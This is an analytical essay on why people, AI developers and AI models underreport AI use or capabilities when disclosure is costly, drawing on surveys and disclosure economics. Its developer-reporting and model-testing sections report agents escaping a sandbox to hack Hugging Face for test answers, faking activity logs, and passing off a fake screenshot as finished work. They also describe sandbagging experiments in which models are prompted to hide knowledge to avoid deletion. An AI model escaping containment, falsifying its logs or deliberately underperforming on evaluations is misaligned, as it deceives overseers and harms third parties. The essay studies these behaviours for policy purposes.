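# Getting truthful self-reports of AI use and AI capabilities when disclosure is costly

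## Who is asked about AI, and what an honest answer can cost them

A self-report is an account that a person, company or AI model gives of its own AI use, abilities or conduct. Much of what outsiders know about AI comes from self-reports. Workers report in surveys whether they use AI. Regulators ask the companies that build the most capable systems to report accidents. Those companies also question and test their own models before deciding whether to release them.

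A true answer about AI use or capabilities can hurt whoever gives it. A worker may lose standing or a job, a company may pay a fine or have to delay a product, and a model may be retrained. These losses are the cost of disclosure. Strategic underreporting means leaving out or playing down what one knows to be true in order to avoid them. An answer is informative if it should change a careful reader's estimate of the facts, so a "no" from people who would have said "no" regardless is uninformative.

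### An employee answering a survey

In spring 2026 Atlassian, a workplace software company, surveyed 1,006 American knowledge workers about their use of AI and whether they disclosed it. Employers use such answers to decide which tools to approve, whom to train and what to forbid. Clients want to know what they are paying for, and economists want to track adoption.

Atlassian also ran an experiment on how disclosing AI use affects what people think of a colleague. Participants all read the same email summarizing a business proposal, from the same imaginary colleague. Some versions included a note disclosing that the colleague had used AI, with varying detail and stated motives; the control version didn't mention AI. Participants then rated the colleague's effort, competence and laziness, and how willing they would be to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a prominent project. The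 title of Atlassian's write-up, *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, indicates that disclosure worked against the colleague. One email from a stranger is weak evidence about offices where people know each other's work, but the experiment isolates the effect of disclosure.

Workers in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) kept quiet about their AI use in front of people who might judge them, even when they knew from experience that AI use was common around them. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose employers banned generative AI. Some of them admitted using it in secret because they did not want to give up a productivity gain that was especially valuable to them because of their disability. If they told the truth, they risked losing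 both the tool and their jobs.

Fear is one reason workers hide their AI use, but some would also lose an edge over colleagues by disclosing it. In a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti, summarised in EMARKETER's *AI at work*, 36% of the workers who hid their AI use said they liked having a "secret advantage".

Falsely denying AI use is also risky. An employer can discipline a worker it catches breaking a ban, and participants in the study of blind and low-vision professionals took care to leave no AI-generated material that might give them away. But much of the harm falls on other people. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reported a survey in which 46% of workers admitted uploading sensitive company data to public tools, and an employer that believes nobody uses these tools has little reason to guard against such uploads. Colleagues also lose the chance to learn from one another.

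### A developer reporting to a regulator

In June and July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability. It confined the AI agents to a sandbox without internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI publicly identified its agents as the attackers five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

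OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, the European Union body that oversees developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California's attorney general also announced an investigation, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. OpenAI might have faced both investigations even if it had said nothing, since the victim had already gone public. Still, another developer could conclude from these events that reporting an incident leads to investigation. More generally, Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than companies that do not.

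Regulators want such reports partly to respond to the event and partly to learn from it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to report each "critical safety incident", as the law defines it, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), this short report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised account of the reports, according to Johnson (2025) of the news site CalMatters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. A candid developer therefore supplies evidence for rules that will later bind it, and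 promises of confidentiality don't remove this further disadvantage of disclosure.

The penalties for false, partial or missing reports are more definite. The law firm O'Melveny puts the civil penalty under SB 53 at up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) gives the EU ceiling as 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the penalties extend to supplying incomplete information. That last provision can discourage early reporting, because a company will not know everything on the first day, but waiting until it does may look evasive. OpenAI waited after one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister publicly criticised the delay, and OpenAI apologised, saying that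 it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation was complete.

### A model under test

Developers and outside evaluators run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A high score can lead the developer to add safeguards, train the ability away or hold back the release. The model's "report" here is its performance, and deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

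*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a simple version of this situation, in which researchers gave models questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In the control condition, a model saw only the question and a request for an explanation and a final answer. In the other condition, the researchers also told the model that if evaluators discovered it had advanced knowledge in these fields, they would not deploy it and would delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). They told it that it could give wrong answers to avoid this, and identified one wrong answer. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning gave the threat, or the need to hide knowledge, as a reason for its answer.

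*Propensities Please* (2026) used a more elaborate story. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that its goal was to help as many users as possible, that a high score would lead to modifications that prevented it from pursuing that goal, and that it should therefore covertly underperform. They also trained the model on invented documents that presented a harmless test as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the story, so a wrong answer could not simply reflect ignorance. Both experiments gave a model a reason to hide its abilities and suggested that it do so. They can establish how a model behaves under those conditions, but not how often it would hide its abilities unprompted.

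Models also report on their own conduct, in summaries of finished work and in logs they write as they go. These reports can be false outside the laboratory. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The developer may retrain a model if evaluators catch a false report, but if they miss it, people may release or rely on a system whose abilities and habits they have misjudged.

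### Where the comparison is loose

The word "cost" does not fit people, companies and models equally well. An employee can fear dismissal. A company has owners, lawyers and engineers with different things at stake, and the engineer who notices an incident may have no say in whether the company reports it. For a model, "cost" means either a training signal (a score used to adjust the model so that some outputs become more likely and others less) or a threat stated in text, as in the two experiments. Both can change a model's outputs whether or not it has interests or cares about being deleted, so the comparison can be useful without settling that question.

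Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, with and without the threat, and compare the answers. This is harder with an employee, who will remember the first interview and may answer differently because of it.

### Four sources of error

A report can be wrong even when the reporter conceals nothing. The reporter may not know the facts, may misremember them, or may understand the question differently from the person who asked it.

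Even AI developers often don't know about the incidents they would need to disclose. According to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), AI companies found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed after the Hugging Face attack became public. Some of those companies could not have reported earlier, however honest they were. In the Australian case, OpenAI may have been both unaware of the breach at first and reluctant to disclose it later. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, while Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) put the delay in disclosure at nearly three months. If the longer figure runs from the breach itself, much of the delay came before OpenAI knew. Workers also cannot report AI use they are unaware of, such as AI that runs in the background of software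 they use every day.

Memory fails differently for each kind of reporter. A worker asked how often she used a chatbot last month has to reconstruct the answer, and may overcount or undercount without meaning to mislead. A company relies on its records, which is one reason *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends specifying the data that developers must preserve. A model usually starts a new session with no record of earlier ones unless someone supplies it.

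Wording can lead honest people to give very different answers. The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024 asked workers whether they used AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) used this question to measure generative AI, but acknowledges that the wording could also cover recommendation systems and decision-support tools. The answers still had a correlation of 0.86 with a separate measure, the share of enterprises using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. This is good evidence that the survey ranks industries and countries sensibly, but weaker evidence about the level of use, because the correlation would be just as high if workers everywhere underreported their use by the same proportion.

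Legal questions have the same weakness. A California official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the same attack reportable under EU law, while Fischer and Presta think this is unclear. A developer that doesn't report such an event may sincerely believe that the law doesn't require it to.

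Changing the consequences of disclosure directly affects only concealment. Promising a worker immunity will not improve her memory, and a company facing a larger fine still cannot report a breach it has not detected. But consequences can also have strong indirect effects. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments trigger, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or do them badly so that it has nothing to conceal. Similarly, if the rule is vague, a company that would rather not report can adopt the narrowest reading.

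A model's low score may look like concealment but have another cause. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that developers can cause hidden underperformance by mistake. A superficial attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may make a model answer poorly without removing the ability, and training a model not to refuse explicitly may teach it to underperform quietly instead. Threats and promises in the prompt did not cause these low scores, so there is no reason to expect that changing them would correct the problem.

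### Errors upwards

Where employers or colleagues admire AI skills, people also claim skills they lack. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) described a survey of 2,037 working Americans for the software company WalkMe, in which 28.3% admitted to having pretended to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% in 2025. Another question found that 32.5% had passed off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7%. Some people may well have both exaggerated their knowledge of AI and hidden their use of it. Because these figures are self-reports, the declines could reflect less pretending or less willingness to admit it.

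Whether people understate or overstate AI's use and usefulness often depends on their audience. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent would probably have been "ashamed to admit" using AI tools, while a lecturer would not tell enthusiastic colleagues about a failed AI experiment. The lecturer's silence makes AI look more useful than it is. Anyone surveying an enthusiastic workplace should therefore worry about inflated answers, and adjusting for underreporting would inflate them further.

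Companies have commercial reasons to overstate to customers what their products can do, and reasons to play down dangerous abilities to a regulator. Models overstate too. Arnold and Llerena recount a case from METR in which a model was asked to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have credited the model with work it had not done.

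### Amnesty, safe harbour and independent verification

An amnesty forgives past conduct for those who report it within a set period. An employer might give staff a month to list every unapproved AI tool they have used, and discipline nobody for anything on the list. A safe harbour is a standing rule against using a report to punish the reporter, provided the report meets stated conditions. Both make telling the truth less risky, but a safe harbour also covers future incidents. Independent verification means checking a report against records, tests or inspections that the reporter does not control. It makes lies more likely to be caught, and it can also correct honest mistakes, which an amnesty or safe harbour cannot.

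Existing arrangements often fall short of these definitions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis notes. This is less than a safe harbour because it does not rule out penalties. California lets developers submit reports confidentially through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, which limits damage to their reputations. A supervisor in the study of blind and low-vision professionals had "turned a blind eye" to AI use several times, but workers cannot rely on unwritten tolerance.

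Verification can be partial as well. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, checked OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack from outside the company, OpenAI limited them to a period of 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity weeks before that period began. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

GovAI recommends testing safe harbours and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. The two can work together, because a company has more reason to disclose in exchange for leniency if it expects outsiders to discover the facts anyway. The closest equivalent to a safe harbour for a model is training in which admitting a fault does not lower its score on the original task. Leniency will do little to persuade an office worker who hides AI use to keep an advantage, since the worker could lose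 that advantage by disclosing it and may have done nothing that needs forgiving.

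## When consequences make an answer uninformative

Whether leniency or checking produces truthful reports depends on how the losses from disclosure compare with those from concealment. Economists have studied this comparison since around 1980, mostly for salesmen, managers and polluters, and their models apply to AI with little change.

### The decision to report

Suppose a freelance translator uses AI and a client asks whether she does. If she says yes, she will lose $1,000 worth of work. If she says no and the client finds out, she will lose $4,000. She puts the chance of that at 10%, so concealment costs her $400 on average. Telling the truth costs her $600 more, so she will do it only if honesty is worth at least that much to her.

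In general, someone with something to report will report it when

d ≤ p × s + h

where d is the cost of disclosure, p is the chance that the asker detects concealment, s is the penalty for concealment and h is the value the reporter places on honesty. The penalty s covers everything the reporter would lose if the asker found out, including losses that disclosure would also have brought. The condition assumes that the reporter is risk-neutral, meaning that a 10% chance of losing $4,000 is no worse to her than a certain loss of $400.

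Both p and s are the reporter's own estimates, so if an employer secretly logs visits to chatbots, its staff will not become more candid until they learn of the logging.

People who face the same loss will still answer differently, because they value honesty differently. The candour rate is the share of AI users who admit using it. Among translators in the position just described, it is the share who value honesty at $600 or more. If the loss from disclosure rose to $3,000, only those who valued honesty at $2,600 or more would tell the truth.

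As the stakes rise, the answers depend more on people's scruples and less on their AI use. Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied a general version of this problem in *Muddled Information*. The people in their model differ in how they would act if nobody were judging them, and in how easily they can game the judgement. Higher stakes make their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour. Frankel and Kartik also found that letting more observers see the actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. For example, an IT department that surveys staff to decide which software to buy may get worse answers once the managers who set pay can see them too.

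### What a "no" is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an answer should change an estimate. Suppose that 60% of a company's staff use AI, that 30% of the users admit it, and that no non-user claims to use it. Out of 100 employees, 18 say yes. The 82 who say no consist of 42 users who conceal their use and 40 non-users. A no therefore lowers the probability that an employee uses AI from 60% to 42/82, or about 51%.

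If u is the share of people who use AI and c is the share of those users who admit it (the candour rate), the probability that someone who denies using AI does use it is u(1 − c)/(1 − uc). The table keeps use at 60% and varies the candour rate.

| Users who admit it | Staff who say yes | Chance that a "no" comes from a user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 18% | 51% |
| 50% | 30% | 43% |
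| 80% | 48% | 23% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% |

Suppose 60% of employees use AI, and non-users all truthfully say they don't. If no user admits it, everyone says no, and the chance that someone who says no is a user stays at 60%. If 30% of users admit it, a "no" lowers that chance to about 51%, which may not change any decision. For example, an employer that wanted to train everyone with at least an even chance of using AI would still train the people who said no. Even if 80% of users admit it, nearly a quarter of the people who say no are users.

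A "yes" is conclusive in this example only because non-users never say it. Where managers reward enthusiasm for AI, some non-users will say yes too. If 30% of them do, the same rate as users, neither answer changes the 60% estimate. An answer is informative only to the extent that people whose true answers differ give it at different rates.

### A false trend

A survey that understates AI use can be trusted to show the direction of change only if candour stays roughly constant. Suppose true use rises from 40% to 60% in a year, but the share of users who admit it falls from 50% to 30% because the employer has announced a ban. Reported use then falls from 20% to 18%, and the employer may conclude that the ban is working even though use has grown by half.

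Reported use is true use multiplied by the candour rate. Here true use rose by 50% and the candour rate fell by 40%, so reported use fell by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Reported use can also rise when true use has not. If half the staff use AI in both years and candour rises from 30% to 60%, reported use doubles from 15% to 30%.

An analyst who doesn't know what share of AI users admit to using it can still work out how much that share would have to change to explain a result. If reported use doubles, true use has risen unless the share who admit it has at least doubled too. Such a large change may be plausible after an employer lifts a ban, but not in a year when the rules stayed the same. Comparisons between companies, countries or departments need the same check, because a department with a strict manager may report less use than one with a relaxed manager even if actual use is the same.

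### Talk that nobody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of strategic communication into two groups. One assumes that people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. The other deals with cheap talk, which is messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot check. Answers to a workplace survey are usually cheap talk. If users also place no value on honesty and would all rather pass for non-users, the first row of the table describes the result.

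Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how informative it can be. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator initially considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants safeguards whose strength matches the danger, while the developer wants them 0.1 weaker. Each is worse off the further the safeguards are from its own ideal.

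The developer will not report an exact figure truthfully. If the regulator believed the figure, the developer would report 0.1 less than the truth. If the regulator added 0.1 to correct for this, the developer would subtract more.

But the developer can truthfully choose between two broad labels, saying "low" if the danger is below 0.7 and "high" otherwise. The regulator then sets safeguards at the middle of each label's range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 would like safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching labels. Developers with less dangerous models prefer the result of saying "low", and those with more dangerous models prefer the result of saying "high". If the developer instead wanted safeguards 0.25 or more below the danger level, even two labels would not produce truthful answers, and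 the regulator would learn nothing by asking.

Crawford and Sobel proved that when a sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's and nobody can check the message, the sender in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, and the theorem still holds. This is a reason to ask for broad categories under these conditions, since an exact figure would be no more informative than the category.

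### Reading silence

A reporter who has verifiable evidence can choose whether to show it. Smith's notes for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the example of students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 disclose. The rest average 2.9, so an employer will assume 2.9 for anyone who stays silent. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until even students near the bottom disclose.

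Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this for a salesman and a buyer. The salesman may conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument. Milgrom suggested that such models could also describe a regulated firm and its regulator.

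A regulator could treat silence as an admission if Milgrom's result applied here, but his model assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Unravelling starts with the people who have the best news, and here they cannot prove it. A developer can show the results of a test it ran, but it will struggle to prove that it ran no others. An employee who never uses AI has nothing to show.

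Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one presented. The same rule applies to a product announcement that gives five safety results out of twenty, provided the tests are comparable and the reader knows there were twenty.

Unravelling also stops short if disclosure is costly even for people with good news. Smith credits this point to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose that proving their grades costs students the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. Students above 2.6 will still prove theirs, while those below stay silent and the employer assumes they have the silent group's average, 2.3. A student with exactly 2.6 is indifferent, since 2.6 minus 0.3 is also 2.3. The silent group is now 30% of the class and includes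 students well above the bottom. If the cost reached a full grade point, nobody would disclose. For an AI developer, the costs include audit fees and technical secrets that a detailed safety report might reveal to competitors.

Another obstacle is that outsiders may not know whether the reporter has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the model Smith presents from this work, some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

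Suppose that 60% of developers run a certain safety test. The possible scores are 20, 50 and 80, all equally likely, and higher is safer. If every tested developer published its score, readers would conclude that a silent developer had not run the test, and would assume the average score of 50. A developer with a score of 20 would then do better to stay silent. So the developers with 50 and 80 publish, while those with 20 join the untested ones. Out of every 100 developers, 60 are silent, including 20 that are hiding a score of 20 and 40 that never ran the test. A careful reader will assume the group's average score of 40 for each silent developer, which is twice the actual score of those that hid their results.

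As more developers run the test, it becomes harder for those with bad scores to pass as untested by staying silent. If 95% ran it, a reader would assume a score of about 24 for a silent developer. A rule that requires developers to run a test can therefore make silence informative even if they don't have to publish the result. Without such a rule, a developer may prefer not to test, much as Arnold and Llerena warned about risk assessments.

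Readers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. The informed players' beliefs about how the others would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs.

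In the grades example, an employer that assumed silent students were average would credit them with a 3.0. Everyone below 3.0 would then stay silent, and the employer would overrate them by half a point on average. A regulator that later learns what silent companies were hiding gets some of the feedback that made players in the experiment more sceptical, but a customer choosing a chatbot usually doesn't.

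These models can make reporters look more secretive than they are. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and that according to one set of estimates the standard models cannot explain how often they forecast it. The models assume that managers care only about the current share price, but managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they withhold news. An AI developer has similar reasons to publish an embarrassing test result.

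### A lower penalty for those who report

A regulator can raise the penalty for concealment, inspect more often, or reduce the penalty for those who disclose. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that such leniency need not encourage the conduct it forgives.

Suppose 1,000 companies must each carry out an expensive safety procedure, and the regulator examines 20% of them at random. An examination costs the regulator $5,000 and always reveals whether the company skipped the procedure. The fine for skipping is $100,000. A company that skips the procedure expects to pay 20% of $100,000, or $20,000, so it will skip only if that saves at least $20,000. Suppose skipping would save 300 of the companies at least that much.

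The regulator now offers a reduced fine, r, to companies that report their own violations. It promises not to examine those companies and continues to examine 20% of the rest. A violator that stays silent expects to pay $20,000, so it reports if r is $20,000 or less. This is the reporting condition from the start of the section, with r as the cost of disclosure and no value placed on honesty.

Before that, each company decides whether to break the rule. It does so if the saving is at least as large as r or the expected fine for silence, whichever is smaller. If the regulator sets r at exactly $20,000, the smaller amount is still $20,000, so the same 300 companies break the rule as before, but now all of them report it.

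| | Without self-reporting | With r = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 300 | 300 |
| Violations the regulator learns of | 60 | 300 |
| Examinations | 200 | 140 |
| Cost of examinations | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| Fines collected | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 |

The regulator learns of five times as many violations, spends less and collects the same amount in fines. Kaplow and Shavell emphasised the savings, but the extra reports may matter more to a regulator that is still learning what can go wrong with AI. They also noted that early reports can reduce harm, for example after a toxic spill.

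The size of the reduction matters. If r were $30,000, nobody would report. If it were $5,000, all violators would report, but companies that could save between $5,000 and $20,000 by breaking the rule would start to do so. A full amnesty sets r at zero. A surprise amnesty that covers only past conduct cannot affect decisions that companies have already made, but companies that expect another one have less reason to obey the rule.

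Kaplow and Shavell relaxed several of their assumptions. If companies dislike risk, the case for self-reporting gets stronger, because companies that report face a certain fine instead of the risk of a larger one. If examinations sometimes miss violations, the reduced fine must be lower. In this example, it would be $15,000 if a quarter were missed. Processing costs can cancel the savings, because the regulator has to handle payments from 300 companies instead of 60. Here, those costs would exceed the savings if each payment cost more than $1,250 to process, though that calculation leaves out the value of the information in the reports.

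The fine is rarely the whole cost of disclosure. Suppose a violation that becomes public also costs the company $15,000 in lost business, however the public learns of it. Staying silent now has an expected cost of $23,000 (20% of $115,000). A company that reports loses the $15,000 for certain, so the reduced fine can be at most $8,000 before reporting costs more than silence. If the lost business exceeded $25,000, companies would stay silent even if the regulator waived the fine. To get reports, the regulator would then have to keep them confidential, pay for them or detect more violations.

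The example also assumes that every company faces the same chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people know theirs is low. A company that puts its chance at 5% expects to pay an average of only $5,000 if it stays silent, so it will not pay $20,000 to confess. The violations that stay hidden will therefore tend to be the hardest to find, and a regulator that treats the reports as a representative sample will misjudge the rest. Companies may also underestimate the chance of detection or the fine, or not realise they have broken a rule.

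Some companies might confess to a small violation to distract from a large one. Kaplow and Shavell extended the model to several kinds of violation and found that the regulator should examine companies that report nothing most often, those that report a minor violation less often, and those that report the worst violation not at all. With reduced fines of $20,000 for the worst violation and $5,000 for a minor one, and a maximum total penalty of $100,000, the regulator would examine 20% of the companies that reported nothing and about 16% of those that reported a minor violation.

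If the authority knows that something happened and is looking for whoever did it, the penalty reduction for confessing should depend on how much evidence the authority has. Kaplow and Shavell argued for a large reduction when someone confesses while investigators have little evidence, and a small one when investigators are close to identifying them. By this reasoning, a developer that reports an attack by its agents before the victim notices deserves more leniency than one that reports it after the victim has announced it.

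Kaplow and Shavell thought employers could use the same approach, for example with staff who admit to drug use or petty theft. Unapproved AI use may be an easier case. An employer that mainly wants to know which tools its staff use, and would approve most of them, doesn't need to keep deterring unapproved use, so it can set the penalty for admitting to it at zero.

### When an answer can be informative

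A self-report can be informative if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some people with something to report lose little by admitting it, or value honesty enough to bear the loss. An asker can test this by putting the question to people whose records already show the answer.
- Reporters believe that a lie is likely enough to come out, and would cost them enough, to outweigh what they lose by telling the truth.
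- The reporter and the asker want roughly the same thing to follow from the answer. In that case the asker should trust the broad category more than the exact figure.
- The reporter can prove a favourable answer cheaply, and the asker knows that the reporter has the evidence. Only then is silence a strong sign of bad news.

Comparing answers between years or groups also requires respondents to be similarly candid in each. There is reason to doubt that they were if new bans, layoffs, fines or promises of immunity came between two surveys, or if there was a change in who gets to see the answers.

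## Estimating how much AI use goes unreported

Fewer people will admit to using AI when they have more to lose by it. An estimate of unreported use can therefore start with the size of that loss. Several research teams have measured it by asking people to judge someone who does or does not use AI.

### What admitting AI use costs

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, all described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In one, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone.

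Their expectations were right, at least about strangers. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. In a hiring experiment, 1,718 people acting as managers chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, and their own pay depended on how well the person they chose performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick the non-user, while those who used it often were more likely to pick the daily user. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the task suited AI (writing personalised emails), and AI users had a slight advantage. An employee whose manager uses AI every day may therefore have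 little reason to hide their own use.

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied trust instead of competence in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. It didn't help to say that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked its output. Unlike in the hiring experiment, familiarity with AI didn't remove the penalty. The two results are compatible, since a manager can expect an AI user to perform well and still trust that person less.

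Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. That gives people a reason to disclose, but only if they think exposure is likely. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure would lower it by 30%. A designer who doesn't value honesty will disclose only if the chance of exposure is at least two in three.

Schilke and Reimann looked for the cause of the penalty in a later study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). Disclosure made people's way of working seem less typical, which made them seem less committed and authentic, and this lowered trust. If the penalty does start with AI use seeming unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

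Some of these experiments described a person without showing any work, so participants may have assumed that the AI user's work was worse. Other researchers kept the work identical. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers the same code with different accounts of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, a difference that Reif and her colleagues did not find. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written. They rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when told it came from ChatGPT than when told it came from another online worker.

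Comparing doctors who say they use AI with doctors who say they never do may overstate what a doctor gains by staying silent. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. But most doctors who hide their AI use don't mention AI at all, and a patient may think less of a silent doctor than of one who says they never use it.

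Atlassian's email experiment, described earlier, did compare disclosing AI use with not mentioning it. Among its 961 participants, those who saw a note about AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague. Atlassian also reports that they judged the colleague ten times lazier, but this ratio is hard to interpret without the starting level, because a rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 5% to 50% are both tenfold.

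The stated motive made some difference. When the note said that AI had saved the colleague time, 43% of participants would recommend them, compared with 51% when it said that AI had helped support the team and client. Both figures were well below that for saying nothing. Among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use, the laziness penalty almost disappeared. Atlassian concludes that culture is "the real fix", but it did not assign people to teams at random, so people who already liked AI may have been more likely to join teams that celebrate it.

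In most of these studies, people judged strangers. Reif told Dolan that the penalty could be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person. The experiments are good evidence that people can be penalized for disclosing AI use and that the penalty varies with the audience, but they cannot show how many people hide their use.

### What surveys of hidden use count

Surveys that ask workers about hiding AI use give very different answers. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports one of the largest surveys. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes two others, by the AI platform Use.AI and the careers site ResumeBuilder. The table also includes Atlassian's survey, the WalkMe survey Lichtenberg described in Fortune, and one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne.

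| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 25,000 UK workers | Have used an AI tool their employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Atlassian | 1,006 US knowledge workers | Are not entirely open about their AI use with managers and peers | Just over 20% |
| WalkMe | 2,037 working US adults | Have passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
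| Use.AI | 7,200 adults in the US, Europe, the UK and Latin America | Would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name | 46% |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | 48,340 people | Hide their AI use | 57% |
| ResumeBuilder | Workers | Have never told their manager that AI does part of their job | Nearly 63% |

Much of this spread comes from what each survey counts. Deloitte's figure covers AI use that goes against an employer's rules or wishes, so it leaves out someone who uses an approved tool and tells nobody. ResumeBuilder's figure includes that person, even if no manager has ever asked. "Unapproved" can also mean either that the employer has forbidden a tool or that it has never considered it. Claims Journal sets Deloitte's result beside a Microsoft figure of 71% for unauthorised use.

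The rate also depends on whether the denominator is all respondents or only AI users. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of respondents had used AI at work. If almost 10% of all respondents had used a forbidden or disapproved tool, that is about 16% of AI users.

Answers to some questions depend on what respondents consider their own work. In the Use.AI survey, 69% said that work was theirs if they had instructed the AI and approved the final version. Someone who believes this can honestly deny passing off AI-generated work as their own. Use.AI also asked what people would do, which may differ from what they have done. It did not disclose how it chose its respondents, and it has a commercial interest in making AI use seem normal.

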